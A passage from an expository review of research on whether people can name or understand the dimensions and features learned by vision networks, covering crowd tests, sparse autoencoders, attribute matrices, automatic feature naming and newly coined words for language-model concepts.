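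They took ten clusters from each network in each of seven purity ranges. For comparison, they added 20 ImageNet categories, using each category's name as its description. Each test used 20 pairs per cluster, and three workers judged each pair, so the table's figure for each group of ten clusters (in percent correct) is based on 600 answers. 25,829 people took part.

| Purity | SeLa, examples | SeLa, description | MoCo, examples | MoCo, description |
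|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 | 84.2 | 89.8 | 78.3 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 94.2 | 95.3 | 93.8 | 95.0 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 97.2 | 94.3 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 99.7 | 97.0 | 98.8 | 96.3 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 98.0 | 95.8 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 97.8 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 98.5 |

The ImageNet categories scored 99.0% from examples and 95.6% from their names.

In both tests, workers were right at least 93% of the time on clusters with a purity above 0.4. A cluster with a purity between 0.4 and 0.5 is as mixed as one spread evenly over about 30 to 60 categories, so its pictures share something closer to an attribute than to a category. Laina and colleagues show some clusters that seem to have formed around a felt-like material or a black circle. Another consists of babies, although its most common ImageNet label is "bassinet". Such clusters support the objection to Liu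 and colleagues' automatic score, which rates a bit as less meaningful the further it is from existing labels.

### Seeing a difference without having words for it

A person may learn to see a distinction that they can't put into words, much as one can recognize a friend's handwriting without being able to say what is special about it. An experiment that only collects names can't separate such a distinction from one that people don't see at all. The 2011 and 2012 experiments had this limitation. Measuring the gap between learnability and describability is a way to separate the two cases.

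The gap was largest for the least pure MoCo clusters, where workers scored 89.8% from examples and 78.3% from descriptions. Guessing hides part of the difference. If a worker knows the answer for a share $k$ of the pairs and guesses on the rest, the expected score is

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2s - 1$$

By this estimate, workers knew the answer for about 80% of the pairs after seeing examples, but only 57% after reading a description.

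Part of this gap comes from the quality of the particular descriptions rather than a lack of suitable words. When Laina and colleagues tried captions that a program had chosen for the same clusters, the score rose to 83.7%, which closed almost half of the gap. The ImageNet categories show the same problem, since they had a gap of 3.4 points even though they all have names. The 20 categories included "admiral" and "monarch", which are butterflies in ImageNet. If workers saw only the word, some may have looked for a naval officer or a king.

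For the least pure SeLa clusters, the gap went the other way, with 84.2% from descriptions and 71.8% from examples. Laina and colleagues explain that a description such as "low quality photo" can be clearer than a few examples. Someone who sees ten blurry pictures of different things will probably look for a shared object and may not think of the blur. Workers also agreed with each other more when they had the description (64 compared with 33, where 100 is perfect agreement). A test that uses only examples can therefore underestimate how meaningful a group is, as can asking people to name it.

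The evidence for distinctions that people can learn but not describe is thin. It comes mainly from ten clusters, and the two scores differ by at most three points in most rows of the table.

However, the pairs were easy. For a cluster of sleeping dogs, the description "a dog" is enough to reject most random pictures, even though it doesn't distinguish the cluster from other clusters of dogs. Laina and colleagues also ran the learnability test with harder pairs, taking the wrong picture from the cluster with the closest average measurements. Scores fell to between 55% and 75%, which means workers knew the answer for between a tenth and a half of the pairs. This is partly because 3,000 clusters are too many for these pictures, so the network may split one concept between several clusters. SeLa, for example, had one cluster of snow leopard portraits and another of full-length snow leopards.

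They did not repeat the describability test with the harder pairs. That test would have been more relevant to attribute discovery, because a discriminative split has to separate images that a classifier would otherwise confuse. People would probably also find those differences the hardest to describe.

### Dimensions from odd-one-out choices

A picture is either in a cluster or not, but most networks represent images with graded numbers. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) looked for a small set of graded dimensions that would explain how a network compares objects, and a second set that would explain how people do.

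The human data were 4.7 million answers to an odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The pictures showed 1,854 kinds of object from the THINGS collection. The network was VGG-16, an older image classifier that researchers often compare with human vision. For each pair in a set of three pictures, a program multiplied the network's activations for the two pictures and added up the products. It recorded the picture outside the pair with the highest total as the odd one out. Mahner and colleagues generated 20 million such choices from 24,102 pictures of the same objects.

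They then gave each object a list of numbers, one per dimension, and adjusted the lists until they predicted the choices. In the usual form of such a model, the probability of keeping objects $i$ and $j$ together and rejecting $k$ is

$$p = \frac{e^{v_i \cdot v_j}}{e^{v_i \cdot v_j} + e^{v_i \cdot v_k} + e^{v_j \cdot v_k}}$$

where $v_i$ is the list for object $i$. Suppose there are two dimensions, "round" and "food", and an orange has the values 1 and 2, bread has 0 and 2, and a ball has 1.5 and 0. The products are 4 for the orange and the bread, 1.5 for the orange and the ball, and 0 for the bread and the ball. The model then predicts with 91% probability that the ball is the odd one out.

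Mahner and colleagues did not allow negative numbers, so one dimension could not cancel another, and they favored lists with many zeros. These constraints make the dimensions easier to interpret. The procedure produced 70 dimensions for the network, which captured 84% of the variation in similarity between images, and 68 for people, which captured 83%.

Twelve people labeled VGG-16's dimensions after looking at the pictures with the highest values on each. Two experts also sorted these and the human dimensions into four types: semantic, visual, mixed and unclear. Semantic dimensions reflected a kind of thing or knowledge about it, such as food or technology, and visual ones reflected appearance, such as round, green or stringy. Mixed dimensions combined the two, such as "green and organic". The human dimensions were mostly semantic, whereas VGG-16's were mostly visual or mixed. The experts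 found a similar visual bias in four other networks.

Farhadi and colleagues used "semantic" to mean "named", but Mahner and colleagues don't. "Round" and "green" are visual dimensions in Mahner and colleagues' sense, yet they are among the easiest to name. The network's visual bias therefore doesn't mean that its dimensions lack names.

The experts rated six of the network's 70 dimensions (8.57%) and five of the 68 human ones (7.35%) as unclear, so the two sets were almost equal on this measure. Mahner and colleagues still conclude from the raters' evaluation of all the dimensions that the network's were less interpretable overall.

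A clear label can still be wrong about what drives a dimension. To check the labels, Mahner and colleagues generated artificial pictures with very high values on a dimension, and measured the effect of changing the color, shape or background of real pictures. The results mostly fitted the labels. But when they compared the network's dimensions directly with the human ones, the network's dimensions only approximated the properties people use and did not reflect them consistently. A name can fit a dimension's highest-scoring pictures but fail to predict its values for some other pictures.

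### Unclear dimensions in 162 networks

In a follow-up, Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, extended the approach to 162 vision networks. They computed how similar each network's activations were for every pair of 22,248 pictures, and put the similarities in a matrix $S$. They then looked for a matrix $W$ with 50 columns and no negative entries that minimizes

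$$\|S - WW^\top\|^2$$

Each column is a dimension with one value per picture, and there were 8,100 dimensions. Because every network processed the same pictures, a program could match the dimensions of one network with those of another. A dimension counts as universal if it has close counterparts in most of the other networks.

Crowd workers labeled 1,059 representative dimensions as semantic, visual, both or neither. They labeled 78% of the least universal dimensions "neither", compared with 4% of the most universal. So the share they could make sense of depended heavily on which dimensions they saw. Individual workers agreed with the majority label about two thirds of the time, so the percentages are approximate.

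In the follow-up, Mahner and colleagues also removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the remaining ones reproduced the network's similarities. This loss had almost no relation to how universal the dimension was (a median correlation of 0.08 within networks). Since the universal dimensions were also the ones people understood, the dimensions people did not understand seem to have contributed about as much as the others. This suggests that there is no strong link between how useful a dimension is and whether people can name it. The evidence is indirect, because they report no correlation between the loss and the workers' labels, and a dimension that contributes to similarities does not necessarily help a classifier.

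### Features from sparse autoencoders

Fifty or seventy dimensions are a coarse summary of a network. Researchers who want a finer one often use a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites the activations as a combination of features from a long list. If $x$ contains the activations for one patch of a picture, the autoencoder approximates them as

$$x \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i d_i$$

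where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ in the network's feature space, $f_i$ is how active the feature is in this patch, and $b$ is a constant. The list is long, but only a few of the $f_i$ may differ from zero in any one patch. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and the hope is that each feature on the list responds to only one.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study that tested such features on people. It compared six vision transformers, which are networks that process a picture as a set of patches. ViT-S and ViT-B had learned to classify labeled pictures. The other four were foundation models, which developers train for general use. DINOv2 and DINOv3 had learned from pictures alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from pictures with text. The autoencoders had 3,840 features for ViT-S and 7,680 for each of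 the other models. In each autoencoder, up to 38 features could be active in a patch.

Colin and colleagues wanted to test features that matter to a network's decisions. They trained a linear classifier on each network, took 559 pictures of different kinds of object, and for each picture selected the three features that contributed most to its classification. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per network.

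Participants saw one artificial picture and nine real pictures that strongly activate a feature, along with heat maps showing where the feature responds in the real ones. One group then clicked on the place in a new picture where they expected the feature to respond. The other group wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In an earlier abstract, Colin and colleagues called this second test "nameability". The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

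To score a click, a program looks up what share of the picture has a weaker response than the chosen point. It then rescales this share so that a point with the average response gets 0.5. If the average response is stronger than 70% of the picture and the click lands on a point stronger than 94%, the score is

$$0.5 + 0.5 \cdot \frac{0.94 - 0.70}{1 - 0.70} = 0.9$$

Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance. In this example, random clicks would average 0.4, but a person who always clicked on the main object might score above 0.5 without understanding the feature.

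CLIP scored each description's plausibility by comparing the text with small crops around the strongest response in each of the nine pictures. A description of some other feature would score about 0.19. A language model scored agreement by measuring how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

| Network | Clicks (of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
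| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models did worse on clicks and on both description measures than ViT-B, which is about the same size. The networks whose features people could locate were also mostly the ones whose features they could describe. This agrees with the small gaps Laina and colleagues found, but it concerns whole networks. Colin and colleagues also show single features that people could locate but not describe well, and others they could describe but not locate, but they don't say how common these are.

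Colin and colleagues acknowledge that plausibility measures only whether a description fits the pictures, not whether it fits what the feature detects.

#### Do better networks have less understandable features?

Colin and colleagues conclude that a network's performance is unrelated to how well people understand its features. None of the correlations between the two was statistically significant, but with only six networks, a correlation has to be very strong to be significant. For classification, the correlations with the three measures were between −0.48 and −0.60, and for dividing a scene into regions they were between −0.54 and −0.77. In a third task, which tested whether the network can identify which patches belong to the same object, they were close to zero. The data are compatible with no relation, but also with a fairly strong tendency for more capable networks to have features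 that people find harder to understand.

The concentration of a feature's response was the better predictor. Networks whose features respond in small areas did better on all three measures, with correlations of 0.91 for clicks, 0.99 for plausibility and 0.82 for agreement. Results from Duan and colleagues' recommender had suggested in 2012 that location matters, and the relation is much clearer here. Part of this relation may come from the scoring, which uses a small crop around the strongest response. The crop leaves out most of what a widespread feature responds to, so a correct description of the feature could still match the crop badly.

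The comparison also leaves out part of each network. The autoencoders reproduced 71% to 90% of the variation in the activations, and participants never saw the rest. When Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on each network from a different random start, 50% to 84% of the original features had a close match in the new one. Restricting the click test to these stable features changed the scores by at most about three points.

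### Old tests and new features

The percentages in these studies are not comparable with the earlier ones. In 2016, participants saw a consistent concept in about 30% of the bits in Rastegari and colleagues' codes, while the experts in 2025 found over 90% of VGG-16's dimensions clear. Deep networks may well learn more meaningful dimensions, but Mahner and colleagues also used constraints that favor interpretable ones and, unlike Rastegari and colleagues, kept only those that reappeared when they repeated the procedure.

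The newer features are also easier to name because each one covers much less, a reason that has little to do with how a network represents images. A split divides all the images in two, and a good name has to fit everything on one side. With 38 of 7,680 features active in each patch, the average sparse feature is active in about 0.5% of patches. It can therefore be as narrow as a dog's ear or a wheel.

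Because the features are inactive for most pictures, researchers tend to show people only the pictures with the strongest responses. Bergamo and colleagues did the same for PiCoDes, while the 2011 collages showed a wide range. *Beyond Top Activations* criticizes crowdsourced tests of feature descriptions for this and calls their results unreliable.

Researchers have largely replaced asking for names with tasks that can be scored, although some still ask people directly whether a feature is interpretable. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students judged the interpretability of features and neurons by answering "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". People can be confident in such judgments and still be wrong. In Colin and colleagues' study, confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30), and participants were most confident about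 DINOv2, which came last on clicks and agreement. The counts from 2011 and 2012 relied on similar ratings, so they probably include some names that did not fit.

Tasks with right answers also have problems. Borowski and colleagues introduced a test in which people see pictures that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, and then choose which of two new pictures activates it. Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of the range, which give almost no information about the unit. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for one network (ResNet-50) and 53.6% for another (ViT-B/32), probably by ruling out the picture that resembled the weak examples. In an earlier comparison, people had scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting the new baselines reverses that order, leaving 23 points for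 ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32.

A stricter test is to have people predict how a feature will respond. In a small experiment for *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 participants studied two features of an autoencoder trained on activations for the CUB bird pictures. They worked out what each feature responded to from five pictures that strongly activated it. They then predicted a low, medium or high response for each of 16 patches in ten more pictures, half of them chosen at random. One feature responded to tree branches and the other to water, so neither described a bird. Sessions took 25 minutes on average. At that rate, one person would need about 1,600 hours to go through 7,680 features once.

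## Using dimensions that have no name

People could not name many of the splits, bits and features described so far, although some of the unnamed ones helped a classifier. A system can use unnamed dimensions as numbers if nobody has to read its output, as with binary codes for image search. Otherwise, the lack of a name makes it harder to describe images, recognize new categories from a verbal description, and use words to correct mistakes. Several systems can do some of these things without a person naming every dimension.

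### Example categories instead of a name

*Designing Category-Level Attributes for Discriminative Visual Recognition* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2013) defines visual attributes by which categories tend to have them, so the attributes don't need names. Each attribute is a list of numbers, one for every category the system knows. The number is positive if the category tends to have the attribute and negative if it tends not to. One attribute is positive for moles and Siamese cats and negative for killer whales and blue whales. Farhadi and colleagues' attributes of the form "dogs have it but sheep do not" also relied on examples, but their program chose the categories at random, while Yu and colleagues' program calculates which categories belong on which side.

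The lists form the columns of a category-attribute matrix, which has one row per category. To recognize an image $x$, the system computes its attribute values $f(x)$ with one classifier per column, then picks the category whose row is nearest to $f(x)$.

An invented matrix with four categories and three attributes shows how this works. To keep it simple, all its values are 1 or −1.

| Category | Attribute 1 | Attribute 2 | Attribute 3 |
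|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Meadow | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Street | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Tall building | −1 | 1 | −1 |

People would probably call attribute 1 "natural" and attribute 2 "tall". Attribute 3 has no obvious name, but a person can describe it as "like a forest or a street, unlike a meadow or a tall building".

Suppose the classifiers give an image the values (0.9, 0.4, −0.2). Its distance is 1.35 from the forest row, 1.62 from the meadow row and more than 2 from the other two, so the system labels the image "forest".

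#### Separate rows and learnable columns

In a supplement, *Additional Remarks on Designing Category-Level Attributes for Discriminative Visual Recognition*, Yu and colleagues prove a limit on how often this method can be wrong. Let $\rho$ be the smallest distance between any two rows, and $\varepsilon$ the average distance between an image's attribute values and the row of its true category. Then

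$$\text{share of errors} \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\rho}$$

The system makes a mistake only if the image is at least as close to a wrong row as to the right one. Those two rows are at least $\rho$ apart, so the image's distances to them add up to at least $\rho$, and its distance to the right row is at least $\rho/2$. If the system gets a share $q$ of the images wrong, the average distance to the right row is at least $q\rho/2$, which gives the limit.

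Any two rows in the example are $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.83, apart. If the images are on average 0.5 from their rows, at most 35% of them can be misclassified.

A good matrix therefore has rows that are far apart (separability) and columns that classifiers can predict accurately (learnability). These criteria can conflict, as attribute 3 shows. Without it, the smallest distance between rows is 2. Suppose every image is 0.35 from its row on the first two attributes, so the limit is 35%. Adding attribute 3 lowers the limit to 26% if its classifier is off by 0.1 on every image. If the classifier learns nothing and always outputs 0, the limit rises to 75%. But the predictions would stay the same, since 0 is equally far from 1 and −1, so the real error rate can be far below the limit.

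The proof applies to images whose categories already have rows in the matrix. For zero-shot recognition, Mazzetto, Menghini and colleagues (2022), in *Tight Lower Bounds on Worst-Case Guarantees for Zero-Shot Learning with Attributes*, derived a lower bound on the worst-case error of any method, given how the attributes relate to the new categories. The bound holds even if every attribute classifier is perfect, so better classifiers cannot make up for a matrix that contains too little information about the categories.

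#### Choosing the columns

Before training a classifier, the program has to guess how learnable a column will be. It uses the visual similarity $S_{ij}$ of each pair of categories, because an attribute that separates two similar-looking categories is probably hard to predict. A simplified score for a column $a$ is

$$\sum_{i<j}(a_i-a_j)^2 - \lambda\sum_{i<j}S_{ij}(a_i-a_j)^2$$

The first sum rewards differences between categories, and the second penalizes differences between categories that look alike.

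Suppose the similarities in the example are 0.6 for forest and meadow, 0.5 for street and tall building, 0.3 for forest and tall building, 0.1 for street with either forest or meadow, and 0 for meadow and tall building. With $\lambda = 1$, attribute 1 scores 14, attribute 2 scores 11.2 and attribute 3 scores 10. A column that separates one category from the other three scores at most 9.2. The program would select "natural" because it keeps forests with meadows and streets with tall buildings.

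Yu and colleagues' program adds columns one at a time. A second parameter, $\eta$, penalizes columns that resemble earlier ones, because the program would otherwise choose "natural" every time. Raising $\lambda$ keeps similar categories closer together but reduces $\rho$.

Yu and colleagues argue that the similarity term also makes attributes easier to interpret, because it discourages splits between categories that people see as alike. They give three examples. They name two of them "small land animals vs. ocean animals" and "black vs. non/partial-black", but have no concise name for the third, which they describe as like rodents, as opposed to tigers and animals with cloven hooves. These three selected examples don't show how many of the other attributes have names.

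#### Placing a new category

Zero-shot recognition needs a row of attribute values for each new category, but people can't fill in a value for an attribute they don't understand. For each of the ten new animals in Animals with Attributes, Yu and colleagues instead asked ten people which five of the forty known animals looked most like it, then averaged their answers.

A simple way to turn such answers into a row is to average the known rows, weighted by votes. Suppose ten people each pick the two categories most like an orchard, and forest gets nine votes, meadow eight and street three. Dividing by the 20 votes gives weights of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, and the orchard's row is then (0.70, −0.10, 0.20). The orchard has a value for attribute 3, although none of the ten people needed to know what attribute 3 was.

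Each person made only 50 choices, whereas a table of 85 attributes needs 850 values for ten animals. But similarities describe animals more coarsely than attributes do. A person can't add that a new animal has spots unless a column corresponds to spots. And if people say two new animals resemble the same known ones, both get the same row, even if a single word would distinguish them.

Yu and colleagues report the best zero-shot results at the time on Animals with Attributes, and better transfer to new categories on both that dataset and ILSVRC2010, a collection of 1.2 million images. The zero-shot result doesn't show how much dropping the names helped, because the people who compared the animals were judging visual similarity. A table of named but strictly visual attributes might also have done better than the experts' table, which includes non-visual attributes such as "hibernate".

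In another test, the program designed 2,500 attributes from 518 known categories and used them to recognize events in videos. Mean average precision rose from 0.075 with the raw measurements to 0.123 with the attributes. This shows that the attributes were useful, but this test also did not compare them with named ones.

Example categories still allow zero-shot recognition through comparisons. They also allow description, but a reader has to work out what the examples have in common. Yu and colleagues did not test correction. A user could say that a picture looks too much like a forest, but this would not tell the system which attribute was wrong.

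They also suggest a way to get names back, which they call semantic projection. The program would replace each column $a$ with the closest column from a set $\mathcal{A}$ that people can interpret:

$$\varphi(a) = \operatorname*{argmin}_{a' \in \mathcal{A}} \|a' - a\|$$

The set could contain named attributes and simple combinations of them, such as "black or white" or "black and white". For example, changing a few values in one column made it match "water dwelling animals". A test was left to future work. Comparing the accuracy of the original and changed columns would show directly how much accuracy is lost by changing each column to fit a name.

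Combinations like these can also distinguish classes better than their parts do. *Learning Discriminative Latent Attributes for Zero-Shot Classification* gives the example of "orange + stripe", since "orange" alone may apply to too many animals to be useful. A dimension that has no single word for it may therefore still have a two-word description.

### Named attributes with unnamed additions

A system can also keep its named attributes and learn extra dimensions only for what the names miss. *Augmented Attribute Representations*, by Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert, illustrates this with zebras, white tigers and elephants, described by the five attributes "black", "grey", "white", "stripes" and "carnivore". Zebras and white tigers differ only in "carnivore", which is hard to see in a photograph, so a program will easily confuse the two animals. Elephants differ from zebras in four attributes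 and from white tigers in all five.

The program therefore needs to add something that separates zebras from white tigers, but it doesn't need to add anything to separate elephants from either. In 2009, Farhadi and colleagues also combined named and unnamed attributes, but they chose the unnamed ones without considering what the named ones already covered.

#### Learning what the names leave out

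Sharmanska and colleagues start with the named attribute values $a$ of each image, which come from ordinary attribute classifiers. The program then learns additional values $b$ between 0 and 1. It tries to reconstruct the image's measurements $x$ from both:

$$\tilde{x} = U_A a + U_B b$$

Training adjusts the matrices $U_A$ and $U_B$, and the weights that compute $b$ from $x$, to reduce the squared error $\|x-\tilde{x}\|^2$. Because $a$ is fixed, the error falls most when $b$ encodes what $a$ leaves out. This version needs no category labels.

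If labels are available, a second term brings images of the same category together and pushes other categories away. For an image $i$, another image $j$ of the same category and an image $k$ of a different one, the penalty for insufficient distance is

$$\max(0,\; C + d_{ij}^2 - d_{ik}^2)$$

where $d$ is the distance between two images in all their attributes, named and unnamed, and $C$ is the required gap. Suppose $C$ is 3 and two zebra images have the same named attributes. A white tiger differs from them in one attribute, so $d_{ik}^2$ is 1 and the penalty is 2. If the program adds two bits that are 0 for the zebras and 1 for the tiger, $d_{ik}^2$ becomes 3 and the penalty disappears. An elephant is already at a squared distance of 4 from the zebras, so the new bits can take any value for it.

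#### When the additions help

The experiments used the Animals with Attributes dataset. The classifiers learned the 85 named attributes from forty animals, and the program then had between 2 and 30 training images for each of the other ten. It added 10, 20, 50 or 85 unnamed dimensions and recognized each test image by its three nearest neighbors among the training images.

In Sharmanska and colleagues' accuracy curves, the combined vocabulary without labels always did at least as well as the named attributes. Ten extra dimensions made hardly any difference, while fifty gave a clear gain. With 85, the gain leveled off when there were few training images, because much of the added information was redundant. Labels usually improved the results further, even with few dimensions, but sometimes made no difference.

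The named attributes were also useful, since learning a representation from scratch gave clearly worse results than adding to them. With so few images, knowledge from forty other animals helped more than anything the program could learn about the new ones by itself.

Sharmanska and colleagues describe the result as dividing the image's information into a semantic and a non-semantic part, but the added part is only what the 85 attribute classifiers fail to capture. If the classifier for "stripes" makes many errors, the program can use $b$ to make up for them, and one of the unnamed dimensions may detect stripes. Others may detect nameable properties that are not among the 85. Nobody showed these dimensions to people, so the gain is not evidence that nameless properties were needed.

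The unnamed dimensions do not help with zero-shot recognition. A person can state in advance that a zebra has stripes but cannot know its values of $b$, which the program learns from pictures. Without training pictures, the system must rely on the named attributes alone. It can begin to use the unnamed dimensions once it has a few images of the new category, even unlabeled ones.

The system can still describe an image by its named attributes. But if it distinguishes zebras from white tigers by the unnamed dimension $b$, those attributes won't explain the decision. A user can correct a wrong value for "stripes" but cannot say what is wrong with $b$, and correcting "stripes" may not change the category if the unnamed dimensions outweigh it.

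### The nearest available word

A program can also take its dimensions from a network's features and name them afterwards, instead of starting with a list of words and training a classifier for each. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) does this for the image-text model CLIP.

They trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's measurements of pictures from CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned images, without using the captions. In the main experiments, CLIP described each picture by 1,024 numbers, and the autoencoder rewrote these as a combination of a few out of 8,192 features. Each feature $c$ has a direction $p_c$ in CLIP's space. To name it, the program goes through the 20,000 most frequent English words and picks the one whose text vector $T(v)$ points in the most similar direction:

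$$\text{name}(c) = \operatorname*{argmax}_{v} \cos(p_c, T(v))$$

Names such as "turquoise", "sunglasses" and "asleep" fit the pictures that most strongly activate their features. The pictures for "asleep" show several species. No person has to look at the features, and naming thousands of them by hand would take hours.

#### How well the names fit

The program names each feature with the nearest word, so even a feature that means nothing to people gets a name. In the instructions for their user study, Rao and colleagues included a feature that the program had named "specified", whose pictures have no clear concept in common.

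The study covered 15 of the 8,192 features: five from the 2,000 that best matched their word, five from the 2,000 that matched worst, and five from the rest. For comparison, it included nine of CLIP's original dimensions, named by an earlier method. For each feature or dimension, 22 participants saw twelve pictures that strongly activated it, with its name above them. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the pictures shared an understandable concept and whether the name described it.

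Participants rated the autoencoder's features as more consistent than the original dimensions, and their names as generally more accurate. Ratings fell as the match between direction and word, measured by cosine, got weaker, and they were poor for the weakest matches. The program can calculate the cosine before asking anyone, so it could serve as a rough nameability model. Some features were consistent but had an inaccurate name.

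These ratings may be too favorable. Because participants saw the word first, it could have suggested a concept they wouldn't have found in the pictures alone. The pictures were also the ones with the strongest responses, so a name that fits them may not fit pictures with weaker responses.

Rao and colleagues also compared the program's attributes with human labels on scene photographs. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of attributes that appear in both the program's list and the human one by the number that appear in either. The autoencoder's features, named after they were discovered, scored 18.3 out of 100, slightly below the 22.0 for a search that compared each picture directly with the attribute words. The lower score is unsurprising because the autoencoder had not used those words.

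The vocabulary also limits the names. Two features got a name for bridges, although one responds to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When Rao and colleagues added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, the program used these names. When they removed the general word instead, the features became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with well-known bridges of the corresponding types. A person reading "lisbon" would have no reason to think the feature responds to suspension bridges.

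A word can closely match a feature and still misdescribe what it detects. The feature "plane" responds to an airport terminal where no plane is visible, and "toaster" contributed to recognizing a junkyard, probably because of a metal surface. These are the same kind of error as the "wheel" classifier that had learned "metallic", but CLIP has also learned which words go with which pictures, so the names it assigns may repeat the confusion.

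#### Using the names

For classification, Rao and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features, without using their names and with a penalty that favors using few features. On ImageNet, it reached 72.9% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for a classifier trained on the original measurements from the same CLIP network. On Places365, a collection of scenes, the accuracies were 53.5% and 53.4%. The gap was larger on the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, at 67.5% and 70.3%.

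Rao and colleagues relied on feature names when they tested a way to correct a classifier. They trained it to distinguish land birds from water birds, using pictures in which all the land birds were on land and all the water birds on water. The classifier used five features for each group. Those for land birds were named "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "forest" and "clic", and those for water birds were named "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing". The researchers then removed the features whose names did not refer to birds.

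| Test images | Accuracy before | Only bird features | Only other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.8% | 89.4% | 60.8% |
| Land birds on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
| Water birds on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |
| Land birds on land | 98.6% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| Water birds on water | 93.3% | 91.4% | 85.8% |

A person needed only ten words to reduce the classifier's reliance on the background. The words could be imprecise, since "gull" only had to refer to something about the bird. The classifier still misclassified more than a quarter of the water birds on land, so the features with bird names may also respond to the background.

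Labeling dimensions with their nearest words therefore still allows correction and description, to the extent that the words are accurate. A user could also list these words to describe a new category, and a system could recognize it without labeled images. Rao and colleagues did not test this, and trained a classifier on labeled images for every task. A zero-shot system would be more sensitive to bad names. If a person lists "bridge" for a new category and the relevant feature is called "lisbon", the system will not find that feature.

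### New words

If existing words fit badly, people can invent one. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people should invent words both for machine concepts that people lack and for human concepts that machines misunderstand. Their premise is that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. One piece of evidence comes from chess, where researchers found concepts in the program AlphaZero that were new to human players and taught them to four top grandmasters.

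Hewitt and colleagues give several reasons for coining a new word rather than using a long description or an existing word. A word is short enough to use often, and it combines with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat". It can also summarize details that would otherwise take a paragraph. An existing word may suggest that the model's concept matches the human one more closely than it does. When researchers found a single neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, they called it the "sentiment neuron". A new name would have reminded readers that the neuron's concept probably differs from human sentiment.

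One objection is that existing language can already describe anything, given enough words. Hewitt and colleagues agree that a description may always be possible, but say it can be too cumbersome for regular use. Another objection is that larger models will come to share human concepts. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the difference between human and machine concepts may grow as machines learn to do things that people cannot.

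#### Teaching a word to a language model

Hewitt and colleagues test the idea on language models rather than image recognizers. A language model represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers add a new word $w$ to the vocabulary and use it in requests such as "Give me a $w$ answer", each paired with a preferred answer and a rejected one. They then adjust only the embedding of $w$ until the model favors the preferred answers. Nothing else in the model changes, so the model behaves as before on any text without $w$.

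In the first demonstration, replacing "ensure" with a new word made Google's Gemma model more likely to meet a minimum length. In the second, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It favored 5 and 7, so even 100 guesses included the right number only about 20% of the time, while ten random guesses would include it 69% of the time. A new word for "diverse" made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

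The third demonstration is closer to the problem of unnamed dimensions. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each request, and the word was trained to capture the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma then gave "extremely" good answers, in this new sense of "good", an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. The answers to a request for a tiramisu recipe suggest what the word means. The "good" answer was a detailed recipe, and the "not good" one was a refusal on safety grounds.

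The difference in scores is modest, and it shows that the model responds to the word, not that people understand it. Hewitt and colleagues did not test whether a person who had seen some of the answers could predict how Gemma would score others.

#### Asking the model what the word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues had a newer Gemma model describe its new words in ordinary English. To check a description, they substituted it for the word in the request and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. The table shows the effect as a percentage of the difference between the model's usual answers and the training examples. For the third column, a second model wrote the descriptions using Gemma's answers to twelve questions about each word.

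| What the word stood for | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| Single sentences | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusals | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |

On average, a long description worked almost as well as the new word (83% compared with 92%), while the best single synonym reached 39%. For four of the seven concepts, the new word was shorter than the description but no more effective. It did slightly better for flattery, clearly better for refusals and much better for frequent use of "like". That concept is easy to state in English, so the description's low score reflects a bad description rather than a lack of words.

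Some synonyms affected the model but would mislead a person. In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a new word that stood for single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" shortened its answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on Gemini, a different Google model. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. They pass the test of replacing the new word, but a person can't learn its meaning from them, so the test alone cannot show that a name is understandable.

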